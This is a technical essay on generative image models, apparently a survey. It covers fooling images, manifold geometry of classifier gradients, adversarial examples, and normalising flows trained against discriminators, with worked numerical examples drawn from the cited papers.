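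Still, the patterns contained recognisable features of the class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the classifier's confidence a little. Many images also worked on a different architecture. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. Ascent on a classifier's score thus finds features that separate one class from the others, but does not require the rest of the picture to be present.

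Gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. A prior that penalised large pixel values made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra label for fooling images, so that the classifier also had to detect generated images, as a discriminator does. On MNIST, evolution still found new fooling images at 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds, when earlier fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network also assigned the new label to 45 of 70 pictures that people had bred by hand, so it had learned something general about images drawn by formulas. The ImageNet results don't show that the network resists other kinds of unnatural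 image, because the second search used the same image encoding as the first.

They favoured the explanation that a classifier divides all of pixel space among its labels, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that natural images of the class occupy. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside such a region, however far the image is from any photograph. They suggested that fooling images could be detected by their low density under a model of p(x), but they could not test this with the generative models of the time.

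### Images with priors still differ from photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested visualisations made with the standard method, including its priors, in *Don't trust your eyes*. They trained a small classifier to tell these images from photographs, and it was right 99.49% of the time on new examples. If the test set held equal numbers of both, the two distributions could share at most about 1% of their probability. The accuracy probably overstates how unnatural the finished images are, because the small classifier also had to recognise images from earlier steps of the ascent, which starts from random noise.

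They used this detector to build a "fooling circuit". They wired a switch behind each output unit of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. The switch passed on the unit's normal response to photographs but gave a different response to optimised images. Feature visualisation of a unit that responded to feathers in photographs then produced pictures of doughnuts. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

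Their second method, which needed no detector, added a term to a layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The term stays at zero for natural images and becomes nonzero only above the highest activation those images cause. All 512 units of the layer then gave nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change. The method works because ascent raises activations far beyond their natural range, where someone can change the network's behaviour without affecting how it processes natural images.

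These networks were rigged, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. In each layer, they measured how similar the activations caused by visualisations were to those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the measure so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. Their activations resembled those of photographs of their class only in the last third, nearest to the output that the optimiser had maximised.

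Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing the highest and lowest points of a network's output is not enough to predict its output elsewhere. Their rigged networks illustrate the converse, that knowing how a network behaves on every photograph is not enough to locate its maximum. This second point matters more for the data manifold.

### The two parts of a gradient

At a point on a smooth manifold, any direction splits into a tangent part, which runs along the manifold, and a normal part, which is at right angles to it. A small step along the tangent leads to another natural image, to a first approximation, whereas a step along the normal leaves the manifold.

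A two-dimensional example shows why training can leave the normal part of the gradient unconstrained. Suppose that all natural images lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with dogs at x₁ > 0 and trucks at x₁ < 0, and that the classifier's score for "dog" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every natural image has x₂ = 0, so w₂ has no effect on accuracy, even on new images. Ordinary gradient training also leaves w₂ at its random initial value, because the derivative with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, the classifier labels every natural image correctly, yet the off-axis component of an ascent step is 99.5% as long as the step itself. If natural images instead lay on a flat 26-dimensional surface in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional pixel space, 3,046 weights would be unconstrained in this way.

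The sensor noise in photographs only slightly constrains the part of the classifier's gradient that is normal to the data manifold. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, random noise changes a locally linear score by about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, as much as a change of the same total length along the gradient. A classifier can therefore tolerate noise well and still respond strongly to such a change.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies along the data manifold, using data whose manifold they knew. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, on MNIST digits. They then used its decoder to generate a new dataset of 32-by-32-pixel digits from ten latent variables, and a second network to label them. These digits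 lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent directions at every image.

They trained a classifier on these images to over 99% accuracy and computed its gradient at each image. They then divided the length of the gradient's tangent component by the length of the full gradient. For a random direction, this ratio would be about √(10/1,024), or 0.1.

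| Direction | Tangent share of length | Tangent share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, ordinary classifier | 0.31 | about 10% |
| Gradient, adversarially trained classifier | 0.68 | about 46% |

The ordinary gradient is clearly related to the manifold, but following it still moves an image about three times as far off the manifold as along it. The parts of the gradient normal to the manifold looked like scattered, unrelated spots. In a user study of 600 pairs, participants picked the tangent part as the more structured 580 times and never picked the normal part.

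Photographs are probably worse in this respect. For CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder with 144 latent variables, so a random direction has a tangent share of 0.22, and the gradients in their user study averaged 0.27. Both figures depend on how well the autoencoder's surface matches that of real photographs. They also enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which adds dimensions but keeps the surface's structure, and the gradients' tangent shares fell. For the enlarged digits, a random direction has a tangent share of 0.012, close to the 0.013 to 0.017 that follows from Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet.

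Longer training doesn't solve the problem. The share of the gradient lying along the manifold started at the level expected by chance, rose quickly in the early steps, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier with no test error can have gradients that lie along the manifold for nearly half of the images and at right angles to it for nearly all the others. Their proof uses a specially constructed dataset, so it shows that perfect test accuracy doesn't guarantee gradients along the manifold, but it doesn't show that real classifiers behave this badly.

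### Robust classifiers as image generators

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an altered version, chosen within a small distance ε of the original to make the classifier do as badly as possible. In the two-dimensional example, an alteration of length ε can lower the score by up to ε·√(w₁² + w₂²). A nonzero w₂ makes this drop larger and doesn't help to separate dogs from trucks, so adversarial training pushes w₂ towards zero. The classifier learns which changes off the manifold to ignore because its training includes images from there.

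In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one adversarially trained classifier per dataset and changed images by gradient steps that raised a class score, without a generator or discriminator. They used this method to generate images from scratch, fill in missing regions, sharpen low-resolution pictures, and turn horses into zebras and sketches into pictures. The steps added visible features of the target class, whereas with a standard classifier they mostly add noise.

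A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer who liked *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* found a number of its samples very noisy and thought that some looked blended from several pictures. This agrees with the 0.68 in the digit experiment, where more than half of the squared length of a robust gradient still points off the manifold, so an image can be recognisable and still lie well off it.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the recognisable gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the score changes less when an image moves off the manifold than when it moves along it. They prove that this property makes gradients lie approximately along the manifold, and that Bayes-optimal classifiers, which output the true label probabilities, have it. Networks trained adversarially, with a penalty on steep gradients, or with random noise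 added to the inputs also had the property. It correlated well with perceptual alignment, which they measured by similarity to the gradients of generative models rather than by human judgement.

A variant of the plane example makes the result plausible. Dogs and trucks now follow Gaussians centred at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, each with variance 1 along the x₁ axis and the same small noise in x₂. The noise terms cancel in the ratio of the two densities, so the optimal logit for "dog" is 2x₁. Ascent on this score changes only x₁, so a sample keeps its original distance from the x₁ axis. It also keeps moving in the x₁ direction past all the dogs, so even an optimal score can lead away from the data. On a curved surface the problem is worse, because each straight step along the tangent ends slightly off the surface and the score does not correct the error.

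A classifier can be too robust. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak robustness, excessive robustness, and a range between them that matches the Bayes-optimal classifier. In the plane example, once ε exceeds an image's distance from the boundary at x₁ = 0, an alteration can turn a dog into a truck. Training then penalises even w₁, which carries all the information about the class.

### Are adversarial examples off the manifold?

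An adversarial example is a natural image altered slightly to make a classifier err. Unlike a fooling image, it usually looks unchanged to a person. It may still lie off the data manifold, because the manifold is thin and even a tiny change can move an image off it.

Two studies with density models support the view that such images are off the manifold. Song, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found that adversarial examples mostly fall where a model of the training images assigns low probability. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers from density models and used low likelihood to reject many attacked images. Both results depend on how reliable a learned density is away from its training data. Bordt and colleagues' digits avoid that problem. On those digits, about 90% of the squared length of a small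 gradient step on an ordinary classifier is in directions that leave the manifold.

The main theoretical objection comes from *Adversarial Spheres* by Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They used data on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, where the manifold is known exactly, and found errors on the spheres themselves, close to correctly classified points. In high dimensions, this is hard to avoid even when the error rate is small. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Even if the errors form a single round cap, which keeps them as far as possible from the other points, a typical point is only 0.14 from the nearest error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

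How far this applies to photographs depends on their intrinsic dimension, not their number of pixels. On a sphere whose surface has only 26 dimensions, the nearest error at the same error rate is about 0.6 from a typical point, which is not a small change. The sphere argument therefore explains few of the imperceptible attacks on image classifiers if the lower estimates for photographs are right, but more if photographs vary in hundreds of ways.

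Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold, but that a search confined to the manifold also turned up misclassified images near correctly classified ones. They regard the misclassified images on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors, which more data from the manifold should reduce.

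*Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) challenges the view that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. It uses a classifier's logits f_y(x) to define an unnormalised density over images, the sum of e^(f_y(x)) over all labels y. Beadini and Masi found that untargeted adversarial images, which aim for any wrong label, were more likely under this density than natural images. This is weak evidence about the data manifold because training on labels alone does not determine the density. Adding any function c(x) to all the logits multiplies the density by e^(c(x)) but leaves every label probability unchanged. The density also depends entirely on the logits, which attacks are designed to change.

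Classifiers can make errors on the manifold, so adversarial examples need not lie off it. But Stutz and colleagues needed a model of the manifold to keep their search on it. An optimiser that is free to change every pixel has no such constraint, and in the measurements on known digits, most of its first step is off the manifold.

### Freezing a GAN's discriminator

A frozen discriminator also gives a fixed score, and some of its training images were unnatural. BigGAN's generator collapsed when the researchers froze its discriminator, though the model was already close to collapse. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, ran the experiment on finished GANs. They first trained three standard types on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000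 more updates.

In all six runs the generator's loss fell quickly while its pictures lost all quality, so the discriminator scored the degraded images better than the earlier, far more natural ones. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) reports the same result on CIFAR-10 for a GAN that had converged to good samples after 100 passes through the data, and similar results for MNIST and CelebA.

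Both teams were studying whether GANs reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network can improve its own objective by changing alone. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that there may be no such equilibrium when the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly. The earlier generator has half the data's spread, and the optimal logit for it rises without limit in both directions. If that generator can shift its samples but not spread them more widely, it can raise its average score against the frozen discriminator without limit by moving all of its samples to one side, far past the data.

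Farnia and Ozdaglar then repeated the runs with one change. Before every generator update, the discriminator could take 50 training steps from its frozen state, with a penalty for changing. The loss now hardly moved and the pictures kept their quality. The penalty measured only how much the discriminator's slope changed at natural images, so the discriminator could lower its score for patterns far from the data with little penalty. This suggests that the generator had been improving its score through the discriminator's errors away from the data, and that correcting those errors as they appeared was enough to stop it.

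The loss of quality was visible in the pictures. Measuring density or distance from natural images would better show how far the samples had moved, and would distinguish samples that left the data from a generator that had also narrowed to a few outputs. The comparison still isolates the effect of freezing better than the BigGAN test does, because the same trained generators kept their quality through 10,000 further updates when the discriminator was updated too.

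## What happens when an invertible flow is trained against a discriminator?

Farnia and Ozdaglar had to judge their generators' samples by eye, because nobody can compute the density of an ordinary GAN at a given image. A normalising flow is a generator whose density has an exact formula, and it can still be trained against a discriminator. Two teams tried this in 2017. Their flows produced better-looking pictures than flows trained in the usual way, but gave real photographs extremely low likelihoods. These likelihoods are mostly evidence that the flows failed to cover the real data, not that their samples had left it.

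### The change-of-variables formula

A flow is an invertible function G that turns a latent variable z into an image x = G(z). In one dimension, with G increasing, x falls in a short interval of length dx exactly when z falls in the matching interval of length dz. These events are equally probable, so p(x)·dx = p(z)·dz, which gives p(x) = p(z)·dz/dx. If G is decreasing, the slope is negative, so the formula uses its absolute value. For example, G(z) = 0.1z squeezes a standard Gaussian to a tenth of its width and raises the density at the centre from 0.40 to 3.99. Ermon Group's *Flow-GAN*, a blog post by one of the 2017 teams, gives the same derivation.

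In many dimensions, G turns a tiny box around z into a tiny slanted box around x. The Jacobian dx/dz is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the box's volume changes. The probability inside the box stays the same, which gives

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|.

The first term is high when the image's latent variable lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second is high when G compresses the space around the image. G turns a tiny ball around z into an ellipsoid, and the singular values of dx/dz are the factors by which the ball's axes stretch or shrink. Their product is |det dx/dz|, so the second term equals minus the sum of their logarithms. With 3,072 axes, shrinking each one by 10% adds 324 nats.

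Maximum-likelihood training adjusts G to raise the average log p(x) over the training photographs. This is equivalent to minimising KL(data, generated), which heavily penalises assigning low probability to real images but only lightly penalises generating samples unlike the data.

### Coupling layers

For an unrestricted network, the formula is nearly useless. The network may have no inverse, and computing the determinant of a 3,072 by 3,072 table takes billions of operations per image. Real NVP, a flow that both 2017 teams used, avoids both problems with coupling layers. Each layer splits the pixel values into two parts, x₁ and x₂. *TARFVAE* (2025), a forecasting paper that reuses the idea, writes the layer as

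z₁ = x₁
z₂ = (x₂ − t(x₁))·exp(s(x₁)),

where t and s are neural networks that output a shift and a log scale for each value in x₂. To invert the layer, one takes x₁ from z₁, computes t and s again, and sets x₂ = z₂·exp(−s(x₁)) + t(x₁). Nobody ever has to invert t or s, so they can be arbitrarily complicated.

Because z₁ does not depend on x₂, the Jacobian is triangular and its log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. If x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5, t(2) = 3 and s(2) = log 2, then z₂ = 4 and the layer contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the log-likelihood.

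One such layer leaves x₁ unchanged, so the next layer has to divide the values differently. NICE, an older flow, uses only the shift t, which preserves volume. It then rescales each value by a constant at the end, so it compresses space by the same factor at every image.

### Every image has positive density

In a coupling layer, the shifts are finite and the exponential scale factors are never zero, so every point in pixel space has exactly one latent vector. A standard Gaussian has positive density at every latent vector, so the flow has positive density at every image, even television static, though that density can be extremely small. At a latent vector of norm 1,000, the Gaussian's log density is 500,000 nats lower than at its centre.

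An invertible flow can in principle produce any image, so its support doesn't show whether its samples have left the data manifold. That depends on where natural images have density, which can't be determined from a formula for the generator's density.

Each pixel value in a stored photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255. These values occupy no volume, so a flow could reach unlimited density by concentrating probability on them. Both teams therefore added uniform noise, one brightness level wide, to every value. They reported likelihoods for colour images in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. On this scale, a model that treats all images as equally likely scores log₂ 256 = 8, and one that produces only a single photograph, with the added noise, scores 0 on its own output.

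### A collapsed generator with good samples

Let the data be a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, and let the generator be G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, εz₂). At ε = 0.1 it matches the data exactly. The first coordinate always matches, so only the second matters. Leaving out a constant, the generator's negative log-likelihood for a value x₂ is

log ε + x₂²/(2ε²).

The average of x₂² is 0.01 over the data and ε² over the generator's own samples. At ε = 0.1, the average negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, is −1.8 nats for both. At ε = 0.01, it is −4.6 + 50 = +45.4 nats for the data and −4.6 + 0.5 = −4.1 nats for the generated samples. Narrowing the generator from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 therefore makes the data 47 nats less likely on average and its own samples 2.3 nats more likely.

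Yet the generated samples are good. All but about one in 1.7 million have a second coordinate within 0.05 of zero, which is half the data's standard deviation in that coordinate. Their average log-density under the data distribution is −2.3 nats, slightly higher than that of real data points. The generator has collapsed onto a strip in the middle of the data and covers little of the rest.

Trying other generators for the second coordinate shows which of these numbers could be used to detect a departure from the data. The table lists average negative log-likelihoods in nats.

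| Second coordinate of generated samples | Data, under the generator | Samples, under the generator | Samples, under the data density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.1, centred at 0 (correct) | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Spread 0.01, centred at 0 (collapsed) | +45.4 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Spread 1, centred at 0 (too wide) | 0.0 | +0.5 | +47.7 |
| Spread 0.01, centred at 1 (collapsed and displaced) | +5,045 | −4.1 | +47.7 |

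Only the last column distinguishes samples near the data from samples far from it. The likelihood of the data under the generator falls only slightly for the overly wide generator, although most of that generator's samples lie many standard deviations outside the data. It falls sharply for both collapsed generators, even though one of them produces excellent samples. The likelihood of samples under their own generator depends only on how concentrated the generator is, so moving the whole strip to x₂ = 1 does not change it.

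The example also suggests why training against a discriminator might not correct such a collapse. The Wasserstein distance from the data (how far probability has to move on average) is 0.07 for the collapsed generator and 0.72 for the one that is too wide. As ε goes to zero, the collapsed generator's distance rises only to 0.08, while the negative log-likelihood of the data grows without limit. Minimising the Wasserstein distance exactly would still give ε = 0.1. But repairing the collapse reduces this distance only slightly, so a generator trained on a noisy estimate of it might stay collapsed.

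### Flows trained on faces

In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained one copy of each flow architecture by maximum likelihood and another as a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). The WGAN copy trained against a critic, a discriminator whose unbounded scores are used to estimate the Wasserstein distance. They usually updated the critic five times for each update of the flow. The data were CelebA faces reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and the largest flow had 19 invertible transformations.

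The WGAN flows produced more coherent faces than the flows trained by maximum likelihood. The difference was clearest for the smallest flow, which under maximum likelihood had learned only patches that looked right locally. For the largest flow, WGAN training gave worse likelihoods than maximum likelihood training.

| Training of the largest flow | Validation faces, bits per dimension | Own samples, bits per dimension |
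|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.27 | 4.35 |
| WGAN | worse than 8 | −1.12 |

The WGAN flow gave real faces a lower density than a model that treats all images as equally likely. All 19,867 validation faces had low likelihoods, so a few odd photographs could not explain the result. Memorisation could not explain it either, because the likelihoods of the training faces were just as low. When Danihelka and colleagues trained with the original GAN objective, the negative log-likelihoods were nearly infinite, so the result was not specific to the Wasserstein distance.

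The score of −1.12 on its own samples is enough to prove that the flow collapsed. A single photograph with the added noise scores 0, and any wider collection of noised photographs scores higher. The flow's output was therefore more concentrated than one noised photograph, as if each pixel value varied over only 0.46 of a brightness level, so the flow failed to reproduce at least the added noise.

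This weakens the link between the likelihoods and anything a person could see. Suppose a generator drew perfect faces but made the added noise ten times too narrow. By the same arithmetic as in the two-dimensional example, the negative log-likelihood of noised photographs would rise by roughly 47 nats, or 68 bits, per dimension, and nobody would notice a difference in the pictures. A likelihood far worse than 8 bits per dimension therefore doesn't show whether a generator covers every kind of face or misses most of them.

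Because a flow is invertible, Danihelka and colleagues could also compute the latent variables that would have produced the validation faces. If the flow matched the data, these variables would follow the standard Gaussian. For the flow trained by maximum likelihood, the first two latent variables had standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.03 and means of 0.05. For the WGAN flow, the standard deviations were 3.95 and 8.96, and the means were 0.02 and 1.62.

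The collapsed generator with ε = 0.01 would give the same kind of result. Inverting it divides each x₂ by 0.01, so data with a spread of 0.1 map to latents with a spread of 10. A large spread in an inferred latent therefore indicates that the generator is too narrow along the corresponding direction. The mean of 1.62 also indicates a small displacement, about a fifth of the faces' spread along that latent. These are only two of the 3,072 latents, and they describe where the faces fall in the flow's latent space, not where the flow's samples lie among the faces.

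Danihelka and colleagues also mapped real faces to latent vectors, replaced half of each vector with fresh random numbers and mapped the result back to an image. The images resembled ordinary samples for the flow trained by maximum likelihood but not for the WGAN flow, which again shows that the WGAN flow maps real faces to latent vectors that the Gaussian would almost never produce. The WGAN flow's Jacobian also had a low rank, with many singular values almost zero, so its samples lay very close to a surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space, as Arjovsky and Bottou had predicted. Danihelka and colleagues suggested that detecting the resulting excessive correlation between pixels might take a more powerful critic.

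### Flow-GAN

In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) ran a similar comparison and added a third kind of training. Their hybrid objective is the GAN objective minus λ times the average log-likelihood of the training images, so the generator is trained both to fool the critic and to give real images a high density. They trained a Real NVP on CIFAR-10 and a NICE flow on MNIST's handwritten digits, again with a Wasserstein critic.

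They measured image quality on CIFAR-10 with the Inception score. A trained classifier assigns label probabilities to each generated image, and the score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted labels vary across images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test images, bits per dimension (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
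| WGAN | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Hybrid, λ = 1 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

The WGAN flow again did worse than the uniform model's 8 bits, and the hybrid fell between the other two flows on both measures. The Inception score is computed from a fixed classifier's outputs, and Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images show that a classifier can be very confident about images that look nothing like photographs. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that samples are natural, though here visual inspection was consistent with the score.

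However, Grover and colleagues took each likelihood from the training stage with the best validation likelihood and each quality score from the stage with the best pictures, so the columns describe different networks. For the WGAN these stages are far apart, because its likelihoods kept getting worse as training continued. Ermon Group puts the eventual gap on CIFAR-10 at a factor of 10,000. The published version of the paper keeps the headline numbers but corrects the unit of the MNIST likelihoods from bits per dimension to nats. It also lists the MNIST likelihoods at the stage with the best pictures, where the WGAN's likelihood is much worse.

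| Training on MNIST | MODE score (higher is better) | Negative log-likelihood at its best, nats | At the stage with the best pictures, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.42 | −3,335 | −3,288 |
| WGAN | 9.24 | −1,604 | +26,350 |
| Hybrid, λ = 0.1 | 9.37 | −3,343 | −3,122 |

The MODE score is a variant of the Inception score that also compares the mix of labels in the samples with that in the training data. Its maximum is about 10 for ten digits. A uniform model has a log-likelihood of 0 nats here, so the WGAN flow with the best pictures was 26,350 nats worse, or about 34 nats per pixel.

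The hybrid model in the table has the same architecture as the model trained with WGAN alone, but a slightly better MODE score and, at the stage with the best pictures, a likelihood about 29,000 nats better. On MNIST, the flow could therefore produce good pictures with good coverage, so the collapse under WGAN training alone was not necessary for picture quality. Grover and colleagues suggest that the two objectives regularise and stabilise each other. The trade-off persisted on CIFAR-10, possibly because the Real NVP was not flexible enough to satisfy both objectives. Danihelka and colleagues also combined the two objectives in their smallest face flow, which produced more coherent faces than under maximum likelihood alone, with a likelihood that was not much worse.

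### A baseline that memorises the training set

As a baseline for the poor likelihoods, Grover and colleagues built a model that learns almost nothing. It places a round Gaussian of width σ on every training image and generates samples by picking a training image at random and adding noise. If σ is small, the samples are near-copies of training images, so their quality scores are excellent. For a range of widths, this mixture beat the best-looking WGAN flow on both quality score and held-out likelihood, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

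The mixture is useless for making new images, so the comparison mainly shows how severely likelihood penalises a narrow distribution. Because the mixture has the same width σ in every direction, a held-out photograph at distance r from a training image loses about r²/(2σ²) nats of log-likelihood, which is moderate if σ is not too small. If a flow has collapsed to a small width ε in some direction, a displacement of r in that direction reduces the log-likelihood by r²/(2ε²) nats. Like the collapsed flow, the two-dimensional generator produces excellent samples but heavily penalises any data point slightly outside its strip.

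### How the Jacobian collapsed

The published version of *Flow-GAN* also examines the generators' singular values at 64 random latent vectors. They fall within a narrow range under maximum likelihood but spread over many orders of magnitude under WGAN training, with a large share extremely small. The hybrid's distribution is close to that of maximum likelihood.

The average log-determinants measure how much each flow compressed space. On MNIST they were −4,170 for maximum likelihood, −5,184 for the hybrid and −15,588 for the WGAN. The WGAN flow therefore compressed space by 11,418 nats more than the maximum-likelihood flow, or 14.6 nats for each of the 784 pixels, which is an average factor of about two million per direction. On CIFAR-10 the log-determinants were −12,819 for maximum likelihood and −21,848 for the WGAN, a difference of 2.9 nats per direction, or a factor of about 19. The two-dimensional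 generator, which is ten times too narrow, shows a milder form of the same compression.

The enormous factor on MNIST is probably due largely to the digits' black backgrounds. In the noised training data, background pixels vary only through the added noise. A generator that outputs constant black for these pixels loses no visible detail, but its singular values in those directions are close to zero.

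Grover and colleagues concluded that adversarial training prefers distributions with a smaller support, and they connected this with mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. The training shrinks the volume that holds nearly all of the probability, but not the support itself, which for a flow is always the whole of pixel space. The link with mode collapse is uncertain. A singular value describes how much the image changes when z changes slightly, so small singular values show that the generator's distribution is thin around each sample. A thin distribution can still pass close to every kind of image in the data. The WGAN's MODE score of 9.24 out of about 10 suggests that it generated all ten digits in roughly the right proportions.

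The collapse also occurred without an invertible network. Grover and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional GAN generator with as many latent variables as pixels, once with the Wasserstein distance and once with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its singular values shifted towards zero in both cases.

The paper also compares exact likelihoods with estimates from two approximate methods. Earlier researchers had used one of these, annealed importance sampling, which treats a generator's output as if it carried extra Gaussian noise and then estimates the density. At the training stage that produced the best MNIST images, this method gave −2,916 nats for the WGAN, −2,703 for the hybrid and −2,584 for maximum likelihood, where lower is better. It therefore ranked the WGAN best, although the exact formula put it last by almost 30,000 nats.

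Grover and colleagues count this as a failure of the approximation, and it is one if the goal is to estimate the flow's exact density. But the assumed noise also changes what is being measured. Adding noise with a spread of 0.1 to the generator with ε = 0.01 makes its total spread 0.1005 and brings the data's average from +45.4 back to −1.8 nats. The entire penalty disappears because every data point was close to something the generator could produce. The MNIST estimates suggest that the real digits were also close to the WGAN's output. However, the other approximation, which places a Gaussian around each of a finite number of generated samples, ranked the WGAN last, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

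### The measurement that is missing

Both teams computed the likelihood of real images under the adversarially trained flow, and Danihelka and colleagues also computed the likelihood of the flow's own samples under the same model. Neither team computed the likelihood of adversarial samples under a separate model of the data. In the two-dimensional example, only this third quantity distinguished samples inside the region the data occupies from samples outside it.

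A high KL(generated, data) would not settle the matter either, although this divergence penalises samples outside the data. Photographs with added noise have a density of at most 1 per unit of volume, measured in brightness levels. Since the WGAN face flow scored −1.12 on its own samples, its KL(generated, data) must be at least 1.12 bits per dimension, or about 2,400 nats in total. This bound depends only on how narrow the flow's distribution is, so it would hold even if every sample were a perfect face.

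Danihelka and colleagues came closest to an independent check by training a second critic to separate validation faces from generated ones, without using it to train the flow. The Wasserstein distance estimated with this critic was about the same for the smallest and largest WGAN flows, so greater depth did not bring the samples closer to the faces. By the same critic's estimates, the samples were closer to the training faces than to the test faces. But the estimated distance is known only up to a scale factor, and it combines the error from faces the flow fails to generate with the error from samples that lie far from the data. The remaining evidence that the samples stayed near the data is that they looked like faces and digits, which rules out static but not a moderate departure from the data.

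### One-way flows

If the trouble is that a generator can narrow at little cost, one remedy is to reward it for staying wide. Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows*, treat the discriminator's score D(x) as an unnormalised log density, so that the modelled density is proportional to e^(D(x)). They train the generator to maximise

(entropy of the generated images) + (average of D over them).

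The ordinary WGAN objective for the generator contains only the second term. Suppose D has learned the log density of the data's second coordinate in the earlier example, −50x₂² plus a constant. The average of D over generated samples is then −50ε², and maximising it alone drives ε to zero. The entropy adds log ε, and the sum log ε − 50ε² peaks at ε = 0.1, the spread of the data.

Computing the entropy requires the generator's density at its own samples but not at photographs. The generator therefore never has to run backwards, so it doesn't need coupling layers. It starts from a small latent vector, appends random numbers until it has as many values as the image, and then applies layers whose outputs never have fewer values than that. Because the flow runs only one way, it cannot give the likelihood of a real photograph, so Ben-Dov and colleagues use the discriminator for that.

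They measured both kinds of failure on artificial data drawn from small two-dimensional Gaussians, so the true distribution was known. They counted a sample as good if it lay within three standard deviations of a Gaussian's centre.

| Generator | Ring: clusters found, of 8 | Ring: good samples | Grid: clusters found, of 25 | Grid: good samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 1 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.5% |
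| One-way flow | 8 | 71.2% | 25 | 52.5% |

The figures for the ordinary GAN come from an earlier paper. On the ring, the GAN produces nearly perfect samples but covers only one cluster. On the grid, it both misses clusters and places samples outside them, so adversarial training does not always sacrifice coverage to keep samples within the clusters. The one-way flow finds every cluster but places more than a quarter of its samples outside them on the ring and almost half on the grid.

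Computing the exact determinant of the Jacobian J takes too much computation for images, so Ben-Dov and colleagues estimate its logarithm as n·log‖Jv‖, where n is the number of pixel values and v is a random vector of length 1. They acknowledge that a single random vector gives an inaccurate estimate, but in their tests on small random networks, following the estimate raised the true determinant in more than 85% of steps.

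However, the estimate can miss a collapse. For the two-dimensional generator with ε = 0.01, the true log-determinant is −4.6, but the estimate averages −1.4, and its average stays above −1.39 however small ε becomes. This happens because most random directions v have a substantial component along the wide axis, which dominates the length of Jv. If the estimate replaces log ε in the objective, the optimum moves from ε = 0.1 to about 0.02, which is five times too narrow. Ben-Dov and colleagues report that the Jacobian stayed well behaved in practice. Their model reached an FID of 42.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 61 for a WGAN with an otherwise similar network, and 22.5 on CelebA, compared with 24.

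### Transformer flows

The 2017 results seemed to force a choice between good likelihoods and good pictures. Later flows show that this was partly a limitation of the architectures. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced TarFlow, which cuts an image into patches and processes them in order. For each patch, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) reads the preceding patches and outputs a shift and a scale:

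zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ(earlier patches))·exp(−α(earlier patches)).

As with coupling layers, the Jacobian is triangular, and its log-determinant is minus the sum of the α values. Successive blocks process the patches in opposite orders. Generation must go patch by patch because each shift and scale depends on the patches before it.

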